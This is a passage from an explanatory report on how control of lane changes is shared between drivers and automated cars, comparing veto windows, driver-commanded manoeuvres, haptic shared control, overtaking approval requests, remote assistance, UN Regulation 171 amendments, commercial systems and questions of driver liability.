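| Average result | Manual driving | Taking back control | Indicator lever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time from the slow vehicle pulling out to the driver signalling | 6.00 s | 7.08 s | 5.90 s |
| Gap to the slow vehicle when the driver signalled | 3.16 s | 2.98 s | 3.29 s |
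| Strongest sideways acceleration | 0.73 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² | Not analysed |

Drivers who had to take back control signalled about a second later than those using the lever, and then steered more sharply than in ordinary manual driving. This difference shrank with practice but didn't disappear, and their speed stayed less steady throughout the 12 manoeuvres. This matters for a veto because nine of the Tsukuba drivers stopped the car's lane change and then made their own. With an indicator lever, they could have chosen the gap and left the steering to the car.

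The 5.90 seconds is weak support for a six-second veto window, because these drivers had no distracting task, knew that a slow vehicle was coming and could signal whenever they liked.

Drivers found the lever more satisfying than taking back control, and Madigan and colleagues report that 60% preferred it, 36.7% preferred taking back control and 3.3% chose neither. Those percentages fit 18, 11 and 1 of 30 people, but only 29 finished the experiment, so the person counted as choosing neither may be the one who dropped out. This is weak evidence that most drivers prefer the lever, because a split at least as uneven as 18 to 11 would occur about a quarter of the time even if drivers had no real preference.

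The experiment also made the decision unusually easy, because the researchers told participants to overtake every slow vehicle and the overtaking lane was always empty. It therefore can't show whether people would check for a motorcycle before moving the lever. A driver can command a bad lane change as easily as approve one, so the car needs to be able to block the command. This reverses the usual veto, in which the driver can stop an action the car proposes.

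Manoeuvre control can also include finer adjustments. Siebert and colleagues let participants use a joystick to start lane changes and to adjust the time gap to the vehicle ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. Participants settled on shorter gaps with the joystick than when driving by hand. Siebert and colleagues warn that drivers might reach for such a device in an emergency, when they should use the brake or the steering wheel.

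### Steering together

With haptic (touch-based) shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel. The wheel stays connected to the steering in the usual way, and a motor pushes it towards the angle the software calculates to be best. The driver can feel the push and follow, ignore or resist it.

A simple version works like a spring:

turning force = K × (the automation's preferred angle − the wheel's actual angle)

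K is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose the software is trying to keep the wheel straight, but the driver turns it 5 degrees to change lane. If K is 0.2 newton metres per degree, the motor pushes back with 1 newton metre, which feels like a half-kilogram weight hanging from the side of the wheel. If K is 1, the push is 5 newton metres and the weight is nearly 3 kg. (These values are invented.) A very high K amounts to full automation, because the driver can't overcome the motor, and a K of zero leaves the driver to steer alone.

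Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) argue for this method in *Haptic shared control*. They say people should stay in control, receive continuous feedback from the automation, interact with it continuously, and either perform better or work less hard as a result. A veto window poorly meets the requirements for continuous feedback and interaction, because the driver can veto only once per manoeuvre and gets no physical feedback from the car beforehand. A driver with both hands on the wheel can feel the car starting to drift left and resist slightly, without having to decide whether the whole plan is wrong.

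An experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), which Abbink and colleagues describe, shows both the appeal of this approach and its main weakness. Drivers with haptic guidance followed their lane at least 30% better and needed about 29% less visual attention. But the guidance always pulled towards the middle of the lane. When the researchers placed obstacles there, drivers with guidance worked harder and hit more obstacles than drivers steering alone. They could overrule the automation at any moment, but doing so took effort when they had little time.

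Later designers tried to reduce this conflict. Mulder and colleagues made the guidance stiffer as the car neared the edge of its lane and based it on a path that cut corners as people do, yet some drivers still resisted it. In the design by Tsoi and colleagues (2010), the software switched to the next lane's path when the driver pushed hard enough, which felt like pushing the car over a small hill. Using the indicator reduced the force needed. Della Penna and colleagues (2010) made the wheel looser, and in very urgent cases unstable, when it pointed straight at an obstacle. The driver still chose which way to swerve. In a simulator, drivers with this system crashed less often than those without it and responded at least 0.1 seconds sooner.

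Frank Flemisch and colleagues instead modeled the balance between driver and machine on a rider and horse. They set out the idea in a NASA report, *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003), and Flemisch (2008) applied it to cars. A rider can hold the reins loosely and let the horse find its way, or tighten them to insist on a particular path. In a flight-simulator version that Abbink and colleagues describe, loose reins gave the automation more influence over the controls, and tight reins gave the pilot more. If the pilot kept applying firm input, the system switched from loose reins to tight.

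Most of the evidence for haptic shared control compares it with manual driving, so it is unclear whether it is better than letting the car steer and giving the driver a veto. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that researchers have hardly studied long-term effects such as overreliance and loss of skill. A driver who gets used to the guidance might also steer badly for a moment if the guidance suddenly stopped.

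In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether the driver and the car should do a task together or take turns at it. One of them argues that haptic shared control would avoid the usual problems of automation, including lost skills and poor awareness of the road. Another argues that traded control is the more promising way to improve road safety. They agree that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. They base this mostly on judgement, since very few experiments have compared the two directly. A quiet motorway is one of the simplest places to drive, so their conclusion offers some support for letting the car handle lane changes there.

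A driver also has to hold the wheel to feel haptic guidance, so it suits a Level 2 driver but would not help a Level 3 driver with both hands on a laptop. Some cars already use a basic form of it to keep drivers in their lane.

### Asking what lies ahead

An automated car following a lorry on a two-lane country road may be unable to detect oncoming traffic. It could hand the driving back or follow the lorry for miles. Researchers at Ulm University tried a third option, in which the driver looks at the road and approves the overtaking, and the car does the steering. Unlike most permission requests, this one serves more to check for oncoming traffic than to get the driver's consent.

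*Click or Hold* (Walch, Mühl and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways for drivers to approve overtaking in the first of its two simulator experiments. Drivers either pressed a touchscreen button once or held it down until the car reached the other lane, and could cancel by lifting their finger. The 16 participants found both methods easy to use but rated the single press higher, at 92 out of 100 against 85. Fourteen would not have preferred overtaking by hand to using either method.

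These ratings came from trials in which the road was always clear when the car asked. The second experiment, *Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019), also tested requests made when the road was not clear. Thirty-two people, averaging 24 years old, rode in a car that travelled at 100 km/h until it caught up with a vehicle doing 70. During the ride, they did a memory task with letters on the touchscreen. The task then disappeared and the car asked, "Would you like to overtake?" When the road was clear, participants took an average of 2.5 seconds to approve.

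After 12 such requests, each participant got one with a car coming towards them, about 246 metres away and travelling at 100 km/h. Nobody had warned them. Waiting for the car to pass would have taken about five seconds.

| What happened | Single press | Holding the button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver waited for the oncoming car to pass | 4 | 4 |
| The driver approved too early, then cancelled in time | 1 | 3 |
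| The driver approved too early and the car had to cancel | 11 | 9 |

Only a quarter of the drivers did what the system depended on them to do. Seven approved too early, then did so again after the car canceled. The car prevented collisions by checking a second time once it began to pull out, when its sensors could detect the oncoming traffic.

Walch and colleagues deliberately designed the study so that participants were likely to make mistakes. The automated car followed only 18 metres behind the slower vehicle, which blocked much of the view, and several participants complained about this. Participants had also learned from twelve clear roads in a row that yes was the right answer. Some may have pressed early because they expected to pull out just behind the oncoming car. That car was typically less than two seconds away when participants gave the approvals that the automated car had to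 cancel. Others may have relied on the automated car to stop them. One participant said she had tried approving and cancelling to get a better look at the road.

Even with those excuses, the result is discouraging for any system whose only safeguard is a person's answer. Drivers also paid less attention to what was behind them when there was a car in front. Only 6 of the 27 with usable eye recordings looked in the rear mirror before approving. Walch and colleagues suggest tracking drivers' eyes and rejecting their approval if they probably haven't checked the road.

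Holding the button appeared to help people change their minds. Those who cancelled by letting go did so after a median of 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.04 seconds for those who had to press again. But only eight people cancelled in total, and 0.12 seconds is too quick for most people to see a car and react to it. Walch and colleagues had discarded four similar cancellations, averaging 0.15 seconds, as probable touchscreen errors, and some of those they kept could have had the same cause. Holding the button is still an attractive idea because a driver who falls asleep or lets go in alarm would automatically stop the manoeuvre.

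Helping drivers see the road ahead might prevent more mistakes than improving the button they press. In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen and colleagues studied a "Sneak Peek" function with 27 people in a simulated Level 4 car. Participants could shift the car sideways in its lane to see past the vehicle ahead before accepting or ignoring the car's request to overtake.

A veto window would be dangerous on such a road. If the car can't detect what is coming and the driver doesn't respond, there is no good reason for it to pull out. In Woide and colleagues' fog experiment, the car could detect more than the driver, so going ahead without an answer made more sense. Whoever has the better view should have to approve the manoeuvre, or at least not be able to approve it by accident.

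### Help from a distance

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat, but it can contact a person in a control centre when it encounters something confusing, such as cones that seem to block every lane. In remote assistance, this person gives information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. This differs from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes over a data connection.

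Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, calls its remote assistants "fleet response". As the company described the system in 2024, the car can send an assistant a question along with views of the scene, and the assistant might reply that a lane is closed. In harder cases, the assistant can suggest a path. The assistant mostly supplies information, and the car's software remains in control of the driving and decides whether to follow the advice.

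The remote assistant usually has time to think, because the car can slow down or wait for an answer. If no answer comes, the car may block the road, which annoys other drivers and could delay an ambulance. The assistant also sees only what the cameras show, and a wrong answer could send the car somewhere it shouldn't go. A connection delay of a second or so matters little when the question is about cones, but it would matter a great deal if the question were about a motorcycle in the next lane.

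That is one reason remote staff would be poorly placed to hold a veto. Suppose one person looked after 20 cars, each announcing ten lane changes an hour with a six-second window for a veto. A new countdown would start every 18 seconds on average. If the countdowns started at random times, nearly half would overlap with one from another car. The person would also have to take in a new street each time. Cars that ask for help only when they are stuck need far less of a person's attention, although a power cut or a flood could leave many of them stuck at once.

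Riders in the back seat of a Waymo choose the destination and start the trip. They can also change the destination, ask the car to pull over or call for support, but they can't approve or cancel a lane change. Asking the car to pull over is closer to a command than to a veto, since the rider can do it at any time and the car then has to find a suitable place to stop. It lets someone who feels ill or frightened end the trip without having to judge the traffic. But stopping the car is an excessive response to one lane change the rider dislikes, and it can't prevent a collision a few seconds away.

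### Who acts first, and what silence means

The table compares a veto window with these arrangements. The times for manoeuvre control and for a question about the road come from the Leeds and Ulm experiments, which used simulators.

| Arrangement | Who starts the action | What silence means | Attention needed | Time needed | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto window | The car | Yes | A check at every announcement | A fixed limit, six seconds in Tsukuba | The driver misses a bad plan |
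| Manoeuvre control | The driver | No manoeuvre | Enough to spot a reason to act | Up to the driver, about 6 seconds in Leeds | The driver commands a bad manoeuvre |
| Haptic shared control | Either | Relaxed hands let the guidance take effect | Constant, with hands on the wheel | A fraction of a second | The driver and the car fight over the wheel |
| Question about the road | The car asks and the driver approves | No | A careful look when asked | Up to the driver, about 2.5 seconds in Ulm | The driver says yes without looking properly |
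| Remote assistance | The car asks | The car waits or finds another way | A distant person's, when asked | However long an answer takes | The car blocks the road or gets bad advice |
| Rider's request to stop | The rider | The trip continues | None until the rider wants to stop | Long enough to find a stopping place | The car stops too late to help |

Only the veto window sets a deadline and goes ahead with the manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond. Manoeuvre control depends on the driver noticing a reason to act, so a distracted driver may stay behind a lorry until the next exit.

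Designers can combine these methods. A car could announce a lane change as it does with a veto window, but let the driver tap the indicator lever to make it take the next gap instead. At Level 2, it could also begin with a gentle pull on the steering wheel, and the driver could hold the wheel straight to stop the manoeuvre before the car reached the line. The driver would not have to find a button, and a slight hesitation could make the car wait without cancelling the plan. But a driver might also hold the wheel straight out of habit, so the car would have to distinguish a firm grip from a refusal.

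## What do current cars and regulations give the driver?

Under the UN rules that apply in the EU and Japan, a car whose driver has to supervise it can now start some lane changes without the driver's approval. It must warn the driver, who must be able to override it, but it doesn't have to offer a veto window. US federal rules don't even require the warning. In both cases, the driver is expected to supervise the car and can be held responsible for what it does.

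### Three ways to start a manoeuvre

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed at SAE Level 2. Governments negotiate it at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva. In the original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), paragraph 5.3.7.2.1.1 lets the car start a manoeuvre only if it hasn't detected that the driver is disengaged. One of these conditions must also apply:

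- Driver-initiated: the driver has commanded the manoeuvre.
- Driver-confirmed: the driver has acknowledged what the car intends to do.
- System-initiated: the driver "is given sufficient notice to react".

In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes a move and may carry it out only if the driver confirms. It must have a justifiable reason for the proposal, show a specific visual signal and give the driver enough time to respond. Even after the driver confirms, the car must check that the new lane is still clear and that the reason for moving still exists.

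The original text had no such rules for system-initiated manoeuvres. The only paragraph under that heading read "Reserved". The phrase "sufficient notice to react" is also vague, because a driver can react by cancelling the manoeuvre, by grabbing the wheel halfway through it, or just by bracing.

The closest thing to a veto in the original text applies when the speed limit changes. Manufacturers may, but don't have to, let the driver "confirm or reject" the car's new maximum speed before it takes effect. The text doesn't specify what happens if the driver does neither.

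The car can act without permission in an emergency where the driver isn't responding. If the driver ignores a series of escalating warnings, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. On a highway, a car with driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane as it stops, if that is possible and safe.

### Filling in the blank

AVERE, a European association that promotes electric vehicles, proposed rules for system-initiated manoeuvres in March 2024, before the original regulation had taken effect (AVERE's *DCAS* (2024)). The 01 series of amendments, a revised version of the regulation, introduced such rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes this version as enabling system-initiated manoeuvres, letting cars skip "hands-on" requests (prompts to put your hands back on the wheel), or both.

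According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments also voted 41 to 0 to delete references to system-initiated manoeuvres because readers might misinterpret them. The deletion must apply to the original version, since the 01 series allows such manoeuvres.

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed the 02 series. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), it extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways, and to periods when the car is not asking the driver to hold the wheel. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, says that on motorways the car may overtake without confirmation while the driver's hands are off the wheel. On other roads, including city streets, it may overtake without confirmation only if the driver's hands are on the wheel. In both cases, the car checks that the driver is looking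 ahead.

| Version | System-initiated manoeuvres | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Mentioned, but without detailed rules | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series | Apparently only on highways and with hands on the wheel | Binding since 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series | Hands-off on motorways, hands-on elsewhere | Adopted in June 2026 |

GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* confirms that governments adopted the 02 series. Amendments take effect after a six-month period for objections, and the United Nations (2025) recorded no objections to the 01 series, so the 02 series will probably become binding around the start of 2027.

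The 02 series also introduces "highway-like roads", which have no marked pedestrian crossings, rail crossings or junctions at road level. From 1 September 2029, countries won't have to accept approvals under the previous version for cars that allow hands-off driving on these roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Three seconds' notice

*Who Is in Control?*, an unsigned post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, says the 01 series requires at least three seconds' notice before the car starts to move sideways, with a continuous visual warning and a sound or vibration. The post cites a specific paragraph, but being unsigned makes it a weak source for a legal minimum. The published summaries of the 02 series don't mention a change to this figure.

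The post calls the three seconds a veto, but it also explains that the driver must be able to "reject or override" the lane change. Because of the "or", a maker could apparently comply by providing only an override, which Regulation 171 defines as using the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission controls, with no way to cancel the manoeuvre in advance. The legal minimum would then be advance notice and an override. A maker can turn the notice period into a veto window by letting the driver cancel with a button or the indicator lever before the car starts to change lanes.

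The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. A driver with both hands on the wheel can hold it straight during the warning, which may stop the car before it reaches the line. A driver whose hands are in their lap has to reach for the wheel first and may steer more sharply than they meant to. The 02 series allows both hands-off driving and unconfirmed lane changes on motorways, which makes a separate cancel button more useful there.

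Drivers in Tsukuba found six seconds too short, twice the three seconds given here, and a driver needs about 5.6 seconds to look up and make an informed decision. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road. But according to Mütze (2024), in the ETSC briefing *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, the original rules let drivers look away for up to five seconds, two and a half times what is considered safe. A driver could therefore look at a phone for the entire warning without triggering the gaze alarm. The chime would probably make them look up, but with less than three seconds left. The 02 series strengthens the monitoring, which may close this gap.

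Monitoring makes a driver's silence a little more informative. The simulated car in Tsukuba would have treated a sleeping driver's silence as consent, whereas under Regulation 171, a car that detects a disengaged driver must not start the lane change. But a driver who stares straight ahead for three seconds looks engaged to the camera and won't have seen a motorcycle in the mirror.

### Is watching the road enough?

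The original regulation's general argument for assistance systems is that they make driving more comfortable and reduce workload. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, helped develop the regulation and welcomed it in 2024 as a gain for both safety and automation, but at that time it did not yet allow manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation.

A reasonable argument for dropping confirmation is that drivers can start giving it out of habit, as Charles Billings feared pilots would. If they tap without looking, the tap is extra work that doesn't serve as a check, and a camera pointed at their eyes might be a better test of attention.

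GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* reproduces the official account of the January 2026 meeting, where China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the earlier rules' effect on safety before proposing more amendments. Norway's representative asked a similar question. The head of the group drafting the rules replied that each new series added uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems in earlier ones. The working party's chair said that regulations were expected to improve safety and that the working party would welcome data. The account records no data offered in reply to either question.

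Norway also stated a reservation about the draft. Its representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought that more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving. If a Level 2 car feels like a Level 3 car, drivers may stop supervising it, even though it still depends on them to catch its mistakes.

ETSC's main objection is that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The regulation's own introduction describes driver monitoring as "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The Swedish test-track study, in which drivers hit an object despite watching the road, also supports the objection. But their car gave no warning, and a lane change under the UN rules would come with one.

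The Ulm overtaking experiment showed that requiring a tap wouldn't guarantee a careful check either. But if the driver is daydreaming and does nothing, a car that must ask permission stays in its lane, while under the new rules it changes lane. ETSC's case about this default is stronger than its case for the benefits of asking.

Mütze argues for a ban on further comfort features at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. He exempts emergency manoeuvres, such as pulling over when the driver has collapsed. The crashes he cites are good evidence that drivers rely too much on Level 2 systems, but he doesn't show that lane changes made without the driver's confirmation caused any of them. It is still unknown whether such lane changes add to the danger, and carmakers haven't shown that the lane changes reduce it.

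### Lane changes in cars on sale

Carmakers already use several of the arrangements. The 2025 manual for the Ram 1500 pickup truck describes a lane change that the driver initiates. A dashed green line on the display shows that the next lane is available, and the truck moves over if the driver uses the turn signal. It crosses only one lane per command, and the driver can cancel with the turn signal.

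If the lane isn't available when the driver chooses to change lane, the Ram keeps checking for an opening for several seconds before giving up. This is convenient, but the truck could start moving over well after the driver last looked in the mirror, into a gap the driver didn't choose.

BMW has sold cars in which the driver can confirm a proposed lane change by looking at the door mirror. Unlike tapping a lever, this makes the driver look roughly where the danger might be.

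Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot suggested lane changes and let drivers choose whether they had to confirm them. With confirmation switched off, the car gave a warning and then changed lane unless the driver intervened, which comes close to a veto window. The setting therefore determined whether doing nothing prevented the lane change or allowed it. Tesla's later system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also changes lane without requiring the driver's confirmation.

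General Motors updated Super Cruise, its hands-off system, so that the car can start lane changes itself. The driver can also request one with the turn signal.

| System | How a lane change starts | If the driver does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ram 1500 (2025) | The driver signals | The truck stays in its lane |
| BMW with mirror confirmation | The car proposes it and the driver looks at the mirror | The car stays in its lane |
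| Tesla Navigate on Autopilot, confirmation on | The car proposes it and the driver confirms | The car stays in its lane |
| Tesla Navigate on Autopilot, confirmation off | The car warns the driver and moves over | The car changes lane |
| GM Super Cruise, automatic lane change | The car starts it | The car changes lane |

None of these systems is known to have a countdown with a cancel button like the one in Tsukuba. The two cars that act unless the driver objects rely mainly on notifying the driver and on the driver's ability to take over, so drivers' experience with them provides little evidence about a true veto window.

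The same model can also behave differently in different countries. In Europe, a system may need the driver's confirmation for a lane change that it makes by itself in America. European regulators can also grant exemptions, and Mütze describes some that let Ford and BMW sell hands-off systems before the UN rules allowed them. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (April 2026) warned that an EU committee could soon allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads, based on a single country's approval. That would go beyond the 02 series, which requires hands on the wheel for unconfirmed manoeuvres in cities.

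Drivers may not know which rules their car follows. For example, the German Road Safety Council (DVR, 2025) points out that the dashboard icons don't show whether a system meets Regulation 171 or the older Regulation 79. Under the older rules, the driver starts the lane change. A driver used to that may wrongly assume that a newer car will also stay in its lane if they do nothing.

### The American approach

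The UN rules don't apply in the United States, where makers certify their own cars against federal safety standards. No federal standard covers how a Level 2 car should start a lane change, so the maker decides whether the car asks the driver first, announces the change or simply makes it. Once cars are on the road, makers have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can investigate them and order recalls.

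ETSC thinks Europe could learn from this, because the EU has no central agency that monitors crashes involving these systems. European authorities check the design before a car goes on sale but know less about what happens after that. The 02 series should help by requiring makers to report safety-critical events to the authorities that approved their cars.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has set a stricter standard. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* argues that a car shouldn't necessarily take over a task just because it can. Even if automatic lane changes are usually safe, drivers who no longer start them are more likely to lose track of what is happening around them.

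In 2024, IIHS began to rate the safeguards in Level 2 systems. One criterion requires the driver to initiate or confirm every automated lane change. A car that changes lanes unless the driver vetoes it would not meet this criterion, however long the countdown, because a driver who does nothing hasn't confirmed the change. IIHS rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings also cover driver monitoring, warnings and other safeguards, so they don't show how the systems did on lane changes alone.

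The criterion is voluntary, and IIHS didn't base it on a comparison of permission requests with veto windows, since hardly any such research exists. It does fit the BMW simulator results, in which drivers who started lane changes themselves stayed more involved. But it favors a tap, even a careless one, over a careful decision to do nothing. That may be right on average, because a camera can't easily tell whether a driver who does nothing has considered the maneuver carefully.

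### Who answers for a bad lane change?

Under Regulation 171, "only a driver is in charge and responsible" in a Level 2 car. The driver's responsibility is the same whether they commanded a lane change, confirmed it or failed to stop it, and adding or omitting a veto window wouldn't change that.

Manufacturers must design the car to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre itself, whereas it only assists with manoeuvres that the driver starts. According to the regulation, the car may not manage to follow every country's rules, but the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". The driver therefore has to make up for traffic rules that the car gets wrong, perhaps with three seconds' notice.

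These statements don't settle who goes to court or who pays, because Regulation 171 governs the approval of vehicles and national law decides who is liable. Courts can divide the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and the driver 67%. Tesla's Autopilot was on, and the driver had been looking for a phone he had dropped. Mütze quotes a similar finding by American crash investigators, who determine causes and not liability. They blamed a fatal 2018 crash on Autopilot's limitations as well as the driver's distraction and overreliance.

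At Level 3, responsibility for the driving shifts away from the person while the automation is on. Mütze argues that to an ordinary driver, a Level 3 car changing lanes on a motorway looks almost the same as a Level 2 car doing so. He finds it unfair that the Level 2 driver has to supervise the car without any training and answer for what it does. The two cars differ technically, because a Level 3 car must be able to handle the situations that can reasonably be expected on the roads where it operates, and a Level 2 car doesn't have to. This difference strengthens his complaint, because the driver has more of the responsibility in the less capable car.

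### What the Vienna Convention requires

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to be able to control their vehicle at all times. As cars began to steer themselves, lawyers disagreed about whether this rule allowed automation. Under an amendment that took effect in 2016, a system complies if it meets international rules on vehicle construction, such as the UN regulations, or if it "can be overridden or switched off by the driver".

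Neither option requires a veto. A car could change lanes without warning and still satisfy the second, as long as the driver could steer back. A further amendment in 2022 allows an automated driving system to meet the convention's requirement for a driver if it complies with national law, which matters for Levels 3 and above. The United States isn't a party to the convention.

An override gives drivers less control than this legal language suggests. They can intervene at any moment, but the override doesn't give them the information or time to know when they should.

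### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for automated systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the machine's reputation and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

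A nominal veto could work the same way. Suppose a car announces a lane change, starts to move three seconds later and hits a motorcycle. Its log shows that the cancel button was working and the driver didn't press it. The driver may have spent those three seconds looking for the motorcycle, but the log makes it look as though they agreed to the lane change. Without the button, people would be more likely to ask why the car pulled out.

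Whether this is unfair depends on how much control the driver really had. Philosophers and lawyers use "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, to mean more than a formal power to intervene. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

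A veto helps to meet the first condition if the driver has a reason to stop the lane change and can act on it in time. The car responds to a good reason if the driver notices the motorcycle after one second and cancels, but not if the driver needs five seconds and gets three, even though the button works. Someone other than the driver can meet the second condition. An engineer who chose the three-second limit, and knew how many drivers would need longer, may be a better candidate.

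By this standard, a car without a veto might give people more meaningful control than a car with one. If it reliably leaves wide gaps for motorcycles because its designers decided it should, it responds to human reasons on every lane change, while a car that drives unsafely but has a cancel button does so only when someone is watching.

There is a serious case for leaving the final say with a person anyway. Billings reasoned that pilots should be in command because they are responsible for the flight. By the same argument, a driver who may face prosecution for a lane change should at least be able to refuse it. People can also recognise things the designers never considered. If nobody in the car had any authority, someone who saw a child in the road might be unable to act.

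These are good reasons to give drivers authority, but they don't show that drivers should take all the blame when they fail to use it. A court could ask whether an attentive driver would have had time to understand the warning and stop the car. The log could help answer this if it recorded where the driver was looking and what the car had detected, as well as whether anyone pressed the button. A driver who was watching a film would still deserve much of the blame, unlike one who was checking the mirror when the three seconds ran out.
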